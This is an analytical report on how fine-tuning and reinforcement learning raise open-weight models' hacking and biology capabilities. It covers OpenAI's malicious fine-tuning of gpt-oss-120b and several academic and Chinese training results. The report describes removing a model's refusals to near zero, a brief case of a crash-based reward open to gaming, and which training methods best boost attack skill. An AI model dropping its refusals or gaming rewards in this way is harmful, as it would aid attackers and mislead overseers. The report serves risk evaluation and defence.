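About three quarters of the improvement came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Normann and colleagues first trained their model to imitate successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model. This raised the number of successful runs from 49 to 95 out of 120, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 112. Imitation also made reinforcement learning practical by raising the starting success rate.

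Kong and colleagues found the opposite with a different set of examples. Training their model only to imitate expert walkthroughs of hacking exercises did not change its score on AutoPenBench. Rewarding it for matching the experts' commands raised the score from one task to three, as did practice in a live exercise without the walkthroughs. Combining these two methods raised the score to eight.

*xOffense* (2025) did much better on the same benchmark using imitation alone. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on worked examples and raised its completion rate from 30.30% to 72.72%, or from 10 tasks to 24. Someone who has good demonstrations and a somewhat bigger model may therefore gain little by adding reinforcement learning. Of these experiments, only Avery's involved a skill for which demonstrations were scarce. Windows Central reports that examples of malware were hard to find.

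The scaffold can matter as much as the training. Without further training, Qwen3-32B completed 10 AutoPenBench tasks in the xOffense experiments but only three or four when Kong and colleagues tested it. That difference of six or seven tasks is about as large as the gain from training in *Pentest-R1*. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many steps they allowed, but an attacker could also change those without training the model.

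Some of the remaining improvement comes from learning to follow instructions. In the cryptography experiment, the share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 training steps, while the share of correct solutions rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the full 250 steps. One of the *Minerva* models, with three billion parameters, scored 2.8 at rating the severity of software flaws before training and 77.1 afterwards. A related model with eight billion parameters scored 76.0 with no training at all. The smaller model's low initial score was probably due to answers that the scoring program could not read, since the model is unlikely to have learned the whole subject in 500 steps.

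Learning to use tools and give readable answers still makes a model more useful to an attacker, but better instructions can sometimes achieve the same thing without training. Normann and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their test with three different prompts. The untrained model's success rate ranged from 21.7% to 42.1%, and the trained model's from 88.3% to 91.7%, so differences between these prompts don't explain most of the gain.

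### Targets unlike the training

All three academic studies kept their test tasks out of training, but some test tasks were more similar to the training tasks than others. The cryptographic test challenges came from the same 50 templates as the training set, with new keys and hidden strings. Ten of the 12 privilege-escalation test scenarios involved types of weakness that the model had practised on, but with different programs, passwords and file locations. Kong and colleagues used benchmarks that other researchers had built.

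The privilege-escalation model solved all ten scenarios with familiar types of weakness in all ten runs. The researchers had left one type out of training, in which the attacker must break out of a container, an isolated compartment for running software. The model succeeded at this in two of ten runs. In the other eight, it identified the weakness but could not finish the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a general open-weight model nearly eight times its size, succeeded in all ten runs without extra training. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model never learned enough about containers in its original training. This explanation fits Yue and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has.

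Normann and colleagues found that longer training did not help models succeed on simulated machines they had not seen. Across four reward schemes, success on these machines peaked at 87% to 90% within the first 400 steps, then fell to between 75% and 87% by step 1,000. The models were adapting too closely to the training machines, where their success stayed high.

The cryptography results are less clear. Muzsai and colleagues trained three versions of their model, two of them with hints for some or all of the training, and tested all three on picoCTF, a public set of 120 challenges that also covers other areas of security. Both versions trained with hints solved 18% of the challenges, 11 percentage points more than before training. The version trained without hints solved 8%, a gain of only one point, although it had been the most consistent on the original test. These scores somewhat understate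 the models' knowledge, because 95 of the challenges include files that the researchers' software could not handle well.

*Minerva* reports similar results for defensive work. Alam and colleagues used five of their 12 benchmarks only for testing. On one of the five, which involves matching detection rules to attack techniques, their eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 14.4 to 40.5. The model had practised this task with rules from other products. Its score rose from 78.2 to 84.6 on a second benchmark and changed by less than a point on each of the other three, which involve picking out names and relationships from reports.

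*Pen-Strategist* (2026) offers some evidence of wider transfer. It trained Qwen3-14B to plan penetration tests, then tested it on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The model's score on one benchmark rose from 72.38% to 85.71%, about two points short of GPT-4o. In a second comparison, it solved 17 challenges, up from five and slightly more than GPT-5 solved. The model had not practised such challenges, though they draw on much of the same knowledge as planning an intrusion.

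These experiments suggest that a specialist model handles new examples of a type of weakness it was trained on but becomes unreliable on other types. Such a model would suit an attacker who wants to exploit one common misconfiguration on thousands of machines. It would be much less useful against a particular organization, whose weaknesses the attacker does not know in advance.

### Detectors that change and networks that respond

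Avery's 8% success rate applies to one product as of mid-2025. Neither Windows Central nor OODA Loop reports a test against a later version, and Microsoft has had more than a year to respond. The security vendor xorlab says the success rate drops quickly when the malware has to evade several tools, though it gives no figures. If a second detector were equally hard to evade and made its mistakes independently, the combined success rate would be 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%. Real detectors share some blind spots, so the actual drop would be smaller.

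*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to plan attacks on two simulated networks. The networks were defended by AI agents that other researchers had trained to spot and repair compromised machines. A second model, which *Trident* did not train, turned the plans into code. The attacks worsened the scores of four defenders by an average of 628% in one network and cut the defender's score by over 99% in the other. The planner learned to avoid decoys and did better than much larger general models.

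These percentages measure a running score that a simulator gives the defender, which can keep falling below zero, not the share of attacks that succeed. They also compare the trained attacker with the simulators' standard scripted attacker, not with the same model before training, so they don't measure how much the training added. The defending agents were easy to beat in one respect, because researchers had developed and tested them almost entirely against attackers that follow fixed rules. None of them could retrain in response or call in a human analyst.

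*Trident* shows that an active defender does not by itself prevent this kind of training. A small model can learn how a particular automated defence behaves if it can practise against a copy. Few attackers have a copy of a company's defences, and its staff are even harder to simulate. None of these experiments tested a trained specialist on a live network with human defenders. Every computer in the privilege-escalation study had a weakness to find, so nobody knows whether the model would stop when it met a properly secured one or keep trying and set off alarms.

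### Small specialists and large general models

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that small specialists match or beat much larger general models and cost less to run. Many of the general models in these comparisons are now old. The survey's examples include a specialist that beat Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, and Kong and colleagues compared theirs with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A specialist that matched those models in 2025 would be well behind the general models of late 2026, which can carry out some multi-stage intrusions unaided.

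Normann and colleagues made a more recent comparison, with Claude Opus 4.7, in April and May 2026. Claude solved every run within the standard limit of 20 calls to the model. With a limit of five calls, the specialist solved 78.3% of runs and Claude solved 66.7%, because the specialist had learned to go straight to the likely weaknesses. The specialist was also about 83 times cheaper per success, at roughly a fifth of a cent compared with 18 cents for Claude, so the savings would cover the cost of training after about 700 successful escalations. An earlier study reported that an experienced professional solved about 75% of the same scenarios, under different limits on time and tools.

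The specialist is less impressive when compared with the model it learned from, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download and which succeeded in 99.2% of runs at about half a cent per success. Measured against that price, the specialist would need around 47,000 successful escalations to recover the $121. Its main advantage is its small size. It needs about 8 GB of memory and runs on one consumer graphics card, while DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 160 GB. An attacker might value a model that runs on cheap hardware without a provider monitoring it, but an attacker who can rent a larger machine gets the same privacy and a better model.

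Privilege escalation is also only one step in an intrusion. An attacker must first get into the network, and afterwards move through it and reach something of value. Even GLM-5.3 completed only a few of the Irregular scenarios that link such steps together. A four-billion-parameter model that fails when a familiar task involves an unfamiliar kind of weakness would probably do badly on them. It could still handle privilege escalation quickly and cheaply as part of a larger system.

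The academic experiments with reinforcement learning all started from models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, which had plenty of room to improve. The experiments do not show how much the same training would improve an open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3.

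## What did OpenAI find when it trained its own open model for harm?

In August 2025, OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on a much stronger open-weight model than the academic groups had used, the 117-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing it, the company trained one copy to be as capable as possible at hacking and another at tasks relevant to biological weapons. The hacking copy barely improved, but the biology copy improved a good deal, mostly because it stopped refusing requests and could browse the web.

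OpenAI's experiment is the most direct published evidence of what a well-funded attacker could add to a capable open-weight model. But it compared gpt-oss-120b with models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer open-weight models can complete simulated attacks that all of those models failed.

Developers had usually judged the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can change. Before release, they modified the model as an attacker might and kept the resulting models private.

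OpenAI measured danger against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so it compared the trained copies with o3. If they stayed below o3, they would be below High too.

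### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The imagined attacker has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker can train gpt-oss further but can't build an equally good model from scratch.

Compute alone may not explain why the attacker can't build such a model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million. The attacker's lack of expertise, data and money for failed experiments therefore matters at least as much.

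Wallace and colleagues used the same in-house software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Outsiders don't have this software, so in this respect the test was harsher than the description suggests. The researchers' supply of specialist training tasks was much weaker, which matters for the hacking results.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. The researchers then added capability training.

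### The hacking results

Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some at high-school or college level and others with no assigned level. The model worked in a command-line terminal and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions. The researchers kept professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training.

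The trained model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to the model card, that score was three percentage points below o3's. Both figures are pass@12, which OpenAI estimated from 16 attempts per challenge.

The models did much worse on OpenAI's five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card says no model solved any scenario even with hints. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional could solve all five.

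OpenAI also tried other ways to improve the hacking score, but none added more than four percentage points. Training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3 produced no gain, although imitation had produced most of the gain in the Linux privilege-escalation study. Having the model propose several next actions and pick the best helped only a little.

An attacker could also simply try more often. To estimate how often, the researchers fitted this curve to their results:

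pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way, so each extra attempt adds less. When α is 0.5, for example, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve implied that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

That number is rough. Wallace and colleagues call their method naive, and according to a chart caption in the same paper, reaching even 50% would take hundreds of attempts. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in a sandbox, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failures would probably expose the attacker.

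### The biology results

OpenAI trained the biology copy to browse the web and answer specialist questions. In early experiments, it had trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers added training material on that skill. They then compared it with human experts, o3, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
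|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

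Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question, while the trained copy beat the expert score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Even with the extra training material, the model scored below the experts on the two troubleshooting tests, which come closest to practical laboratory problems.

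SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained copies of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. According to the model card, however, SecureBio found the trained model less reliable and less thorough than o3, and the browsing setup for DeepSeek R1 made the comparison with that model uncertain.

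Asking the model the same multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's original training data, but this did not seem to matter. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting the material back, but they did not test this, and they list that omission among the reasons their study may have underestimated the model.

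OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do, and the company counted the results in favour of release. The comparison behind that conclusion is uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival open-weight models.

### Why did the more checkable field gain less?

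The biology copy gained more than the hacking copy, the opposite of what one would expect from Jason Wei's argument about verification. But the two fields did not start from the same position. The biology gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding browsing, which helped little in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests. The hacking copy was trained with a browser but did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up helpful information in only 4%.

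The study also did not compare a field where software can check the results with one where it can't. OpenAI's biology tests were written questions that software could grade. Neither the training nor the tests included laboratory work, the part of biology that software can't check. This leaves the question of why practice on 264 checkable hacking challenges taught the model so little.

Wallace and colleagues answer that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). Most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. More security practice would not obviously fix those problems.

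This helps explain why the small academic models gained so much more. Some of them could barely use their tools or give answers in a readable format before training, so training could still bring easy improvements. OpenAI had already made most of those improvements in gpt-oss.

But a model that fails challenges because it gives up early should be able to learn persistence if it is rewarded for solving them. The earlier training had also not removed the bad habits, so it had left room for improvement. Open-weight models have since become much better at long tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 keeps track of an attack and recovers from failed approaches more consistently than the earlier GLM-5.2. These general failures were therefore a limit of one model and one training run.

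The small number of tasks is probably the best rival explanation. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts for its reinforcement learning, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI did. OpenAI's set was also uneven, with plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Developers who have since trained open-weight models on many more security tasks report larger gains.

The model's scores on its own training challenges would help to test this explanation. High scores would suggest that the model had learned its 264 tasks but could not apply the lessons to harder ones, while low scores would suggest that it had not learned much. OpenAI left the trained copy's high-school and college results out of its comparison because training on those challenges had given the model an unfair advantage. That is a sound choice when measuring skill, but without those results outsiders cannot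 tell which case is true.

A better scaffold might also have helped. OpenAI's model had only basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems that split an attack among several agents did better. But it would probably have raised the untrained model's scores too. It would have increased the gain from training only if it had let the model sometimes solve tasks it otherwise always failed.

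The starting success rate was too low on the cyber ranges, where a trainer who rewarded only complete success would have had almost nothing to reward. The model card reports 30 trials for each evaluation. A model that succeeded once in 50 tries would still fail all 30 more than half the time, so the true rate may not have been zero, but it was low. However, OpenAI did not train on the ranges, so this can't explain the result on the professional challenges. On the training challenges, the starting success rate may have been too high. The untrained model already did well at high-school level, and a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many groups contained both successes and failures.

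OpenAI's main measure, pass@12, may also have hidden some improvement. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly raises pass@1. If training doubled the model's success rate on a challenge from 30% to 60%, its pass@12 would rise only from 98.6% to almost 100%. The copy may have become more reliable at challenges it could already solve without scoring much higher. That reliability would matter to an attacker with one chance at a live system.

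Both explanations can be true, since earlier training had probably used up the easy gains and 264 tasks were probably too few to produce the harder ones. The result is good evidence that a short course of extra security training did not transform gpt-oss-120b, but much weaker evidence about what a larger and more varied set of tasks would do.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method before release: the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

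OpenAI asked METR only to recommend better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, or additional tests, that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR initially saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

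METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It was mainly concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. This was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests for o3 on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's score on it might determine whether the model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' scores. OpenAI corrected it, reran all the models, and added training material that resembled the test more closely. OpenAI also stated its assumptions about the attacker and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of skill.

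METR classed five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. It says OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

OpenAI turned down an urgent recommendation to apply a stronger scaffold to every test. It had tried one in some experiments and expected little more from repeating the rest. Simple scaffolds could still have held the model back. OpenAI also declined to measure how far an open-weight model could fill the gaps left when closed models refuse. It argued that closed models already answered most of its test questions, which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the measurement would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

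METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would put a model in the High category or explained how it chose them. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Readers of the study can therefore check that the trained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that o3 was below High.

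METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its account, so the review was not fully independent. METR says it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and that its conclusions did not change.

METR also points out that a biology company with more resources than the study's imagined attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker without those resources could then start from the improved model, a case outside the study's assumptions.

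### Malicious fine-tuning as a test before release

Wallace said the experiment was meant to estimate "a rough 'upper bound'" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the model card says the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold or better training could raise them. Testing a model trained for harm gives a more realistic estimate of what an attacker's model could do than testing the released version. However, it shows only what one team achieved with the methods of the time, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the weights are public.

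There is also no standard way to run such a test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that results can depend heavily on the training data and settings, and that trying every combination would take too much computing. Attackers can also change a model without fine-tuning it, for example by merging it with another model or editing its weights directly. If developers test only one kind of attack, they may be tempted to build superficial safeguards that resist only that kind.

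Few developers seem to have run even one such test. In August 2026, a year after OpenAI's study, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Some developers now endorse the idea. In November 2026, the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which describes worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing weights. The framework would allow full release only if the risk from maliciously fine-tuned versions is also acceptable, and it calls for developers to test again after any material change to a model's training or tools.

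Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say in that account whether the evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

The closest recent work is *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026), in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. AISI found that the filtering selectively removed the targeted abilities, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models are small and specialized, so the result can't substitute for repeating the gpt-oss study on a current language model.

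Repeating OpenAI's experiment in cybersecurity now would mean starting with a much more capable model. Irregular reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, its set of tests of long attacks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has now solved some of them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 that month and found it well behind the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Forkast reports that it still completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

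One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the true success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is near 10%, about four in five groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success to reward. gpt-oss-120b produced no unaided successes to reward on any of OpenAI's five ranges, four of which OpenAI rated as easy.

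## What do developers gain by training open models on security tasks?

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking challenges, and its score barely rose. Chinese developers have since added security tasks to the training of much larger models and report much larger gains. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 94.0% on CyberGym, a test of triggering known software flaws, compared with 40.0% for the company's previous model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of turning flaws into attacks, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended.

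Security tasks were only one part of each company's training programme, so the headline gains have several causes. The most informative results come from a few comparisons in which fewer things changed.

### An archive of known flaws

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, gave its model real programs with known flaws and rewarded it for creating inputs that triggered them. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source software for years so that maintainers can fix it.

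The archive suits training at scale because other people have already confirmed its flaws by hand. *MiMo-V2.6* puts the number of confirmed flaws in the tens of thousands, far more than any other kind of security task offers. Each flaw comes with a record of what went wrong, which can serve as an answer key. The programs run on the trainer's own machines, so every attempt can start from the same conditions. The testing company Vals AI explains that other researchers have packaged many of the flaws so that anyone can reproduce them.

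A crash alone is a poor check because a model could earn its reward by repeatedly causing the easiest crash. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that AI agents trying to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered another. Those accidents exposed 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws.

An attacker might welcome such accidents, but few crashes are useful. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the IT company noze's analysis of Z.ai's model and the benchmarks, reports that the CyberGym researchers collected 759 crashes in a separate search for previously unknown flaws. After checking by hand, they confirmed nine such flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

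CyberGym uses a stricter check, which accepts an input only if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Xiaomi found that this check can also give wrong results. If the original repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the check rejects it. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result.

AI judges gave different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. A judge also costs far more to run than a simple program. Xiaomi instead used a fixed rule that compares each crash with the archive's record of the flaw. The rule always gives the same verdict and costs almost nothing to run.

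Xiaomi used AI graders for coding tasks to reward good solutions over ones that merely passed the tests. Grading used 12.7% of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its larger model.

### What MiMo-V2.6 gained

Xiaomi trained two versions, Flash with 310 billion parameters and Pro with about a trillion. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with those of the previous Pro model.

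| Test | Task | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's internal security test | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproduce complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a flaw into an attack, with credit for each stage | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Develop a working attack | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

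These scores compare different models, and security training was not the only difference between them. MiMo-V2.6 also had new general training and learned to imitate good examples before reinforcement learning began. In Xiaomi's results on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, the previous Pro model scored 19.0, while the new one scored 58.4 when reinforcement learning started and 72.6 by the end. Reinforcement learning therefore produced about a quarter of the gain in coding. Its share of the gain in security could be larger or smaller.

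Xiaomi corrected faulty tasks in CyberGym before using it, so its scores can't be compared with those of other developers. Scores also depend heavily on what the model is told about each flaw. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.45% of tasks when given only the source code and in 17.12% when given the fullest information, according to figures that noze quotes from the CyberGym paper.

The other problem is that the software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark come from the same archive as Xiaomi's training tasks. Xiaomi's account of its security training does not mention removing those flaws from the training set, so the model may have practised on some of them.

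The remaining public tests are better evidence of a general gain, because they require more than Xiaomi's training tasks did. Flash and Pro learned to trigger known flaws about equally well, and their scores on CyberGym are level. Pro, the larger version, is much better at harder, less familiar work, scoring nearly twice as high as Flash on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Some of that advantage may come from more computing power, since Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

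### A small model trained on security alone

Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning in security. It first trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, to imitate MiMo's work in coding, security and other fields. It then made copies and trained each one with reinforcement learning in a single field, using about 1,000 tasks for the security copy.

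On a small version of Xiaomi's internal security test, the original Qwen model scored 5.7%. Imitation raised the score to 31.3%, and reinforcement learning on security tasks then raised it to 47.0%. Imitation thus accounted for about 60% of the total gain. The Linux privilege-escalation study found a similar pattern.

Most of the security gain looks specific to security. The original model already solved 60% of the problems in a standard software repair test, and imitation raised that score by only about one point. Its low starting score on security tasks was therefore probably not just due to an inability to use its tools.

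However, the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. The experiment shows that training on 1,000 tasks can make a small model much better at triggering known flaws, but not whether the model also became better at building attacks.

### GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 in April. SemiAnalysis reports that the two models' published configuration files are identical apart from a software version number. The models therefore have the same architecture, but they may not share the same original training.

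GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 have similar science and mathematics scores, which suggests that they share a base model. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5 scored 86.0 and GLM-5.1 scored 86.2. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, they scored 95.4 and 95.3. A new base model would probably have changed these scores more. If the two models do share a base, the difference between their CyberGym scores comes from later training.

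According to noze, the public CyberGym leaderboard listed GLM-5 at 43.2% and GLM-5.1 at 68.7% on 18 August 2026. Z.ai submitted both results, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as the scaffold. But Z.ai's model card for the newer model, *GLM-5.1*, gives GLM-5 a score of 48.3%, so the gain is either 25.5 or 20.4 points, depending on which GLM-5 score one uses.

The later training may not have been mainly on security tasks. Z.ai presented GLM-5.1 as a model for software engineering that could keep improving its work over hundreds of rounds. Triggering a flaw in a large program also takes many attempts, so greater persistence alone could have raised the score.

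A better scaffold then added almost as much as the training had. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in its own multi-agent security system and solved 1,265 of 1,506 CyberGym tasks (84.0%), 15.3 points more than Z.ai got with the same model. GLM-5.3, two releases later, scored 84.5% in Claude Code. On this benchmark, at least, someone with a good scaffold could have nearly matched the newer model without further training.

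Scores this high are also hard to compare. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than improvement in practical skill. CyberGym is therefore a poor guide to further progress, and tests of whether a model can build attacks are more useful.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. This makes the comparison cleaner than Xiaomi's, but it still doesn't separate the effect of security practice from that of the rest of the training.

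Z.ai applied its existing training method to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Many of the coding tasks resembled long engineering jobs, such as finding out why a system had slowed down, fixing it and proving the fix worked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also reports that the model practised security tasks in controlled environments.

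The table shows Z.ai's results. The two ExploitGym rows allow different amounts of time per task.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 | 293 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |

Z.ai calls the security gains "emergent" and says they came faster than it expected. The model improved most at the later stages of an attack, although the company had set out to make it better at finding flaws.

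The gains in finding flaws and in exploiting them differ less than the table suggests. GLM-5.2 already scored 77.2% on CyberGym, so it had little room to improve. Further training closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score there, and about 40% of the gap on ExploitBench. Finding and triggering a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, so it isn't surprising that training a model to do the first makes it somewhat better at the second. Xiaomi trained its model to trigger flaws and also saw higher scores for building attacks, though it compared two different generations of model.

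GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, but the benchmark gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements, so the score doesn't mean that the model completed about half the attacks. The tasks use 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and Z.ai's score combines the best results from three versions of each task. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests, but it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, when the British and American AI institutes tested it on the same 41 flaws. The strongest closed models reached that outcome about 20 times on average.

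The scores can also understate a model's usefulness to an attacker, who would be satisfied with any route that works on a real target. ExploitBench measured how often a model reached an achievement through the intended flaw, and the share ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% depending on the model, according to noze.

### A two-week delay

Because of these results, Z.ai staged GLM-5.3's release, holding back the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

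A delay can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same model. Z.ai opened a public register of flaws on the day of the announcement. Four days later it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, and all but 53 were under embargo. Two weeks was probably too short for maintainers to deal with all of them. The register overstates what the model did alone, because outside security teams submitted many of the findings, and one company accounted for 56%.

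Z.ai has since released the weights, and the hosting site Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in a month. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use the weights.

### Why did these models gain more than gpt-oss?

A better check is the least likely explanation, because OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges already had a nearly perfect one. Xiaomi's check still mattered, because it turned a very large archive into usable training tasks.

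The number of tasks probably made a difference. Xiaomi's nine-billion-parameter model gained 15.7 points from reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks, roughly four times as many as OpenAI used. But Xiaomi tested its model on the same kind of task it trained on, while OpenAI trained on easier challenges and tested on professional ones. OpenAI's gain might have been larger on a test closer to its training, and Xiaomi's might have been smaller on a harder test.

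General training may matter even more for building attacks. gpt-oss failed mostly because of general faults such as giving up too early, and practice on long coding jobs addresses those more directly than another set of hacking challenges would. Security made up only 4% of MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning tasks, while coding made up 68%. GLM-5.3 improved by about 21 points on DeepSWE while also improving in security. To separate the effects of general and security training, a developer would have to repeat the training without the security tasks, and neither company has reported doing so.

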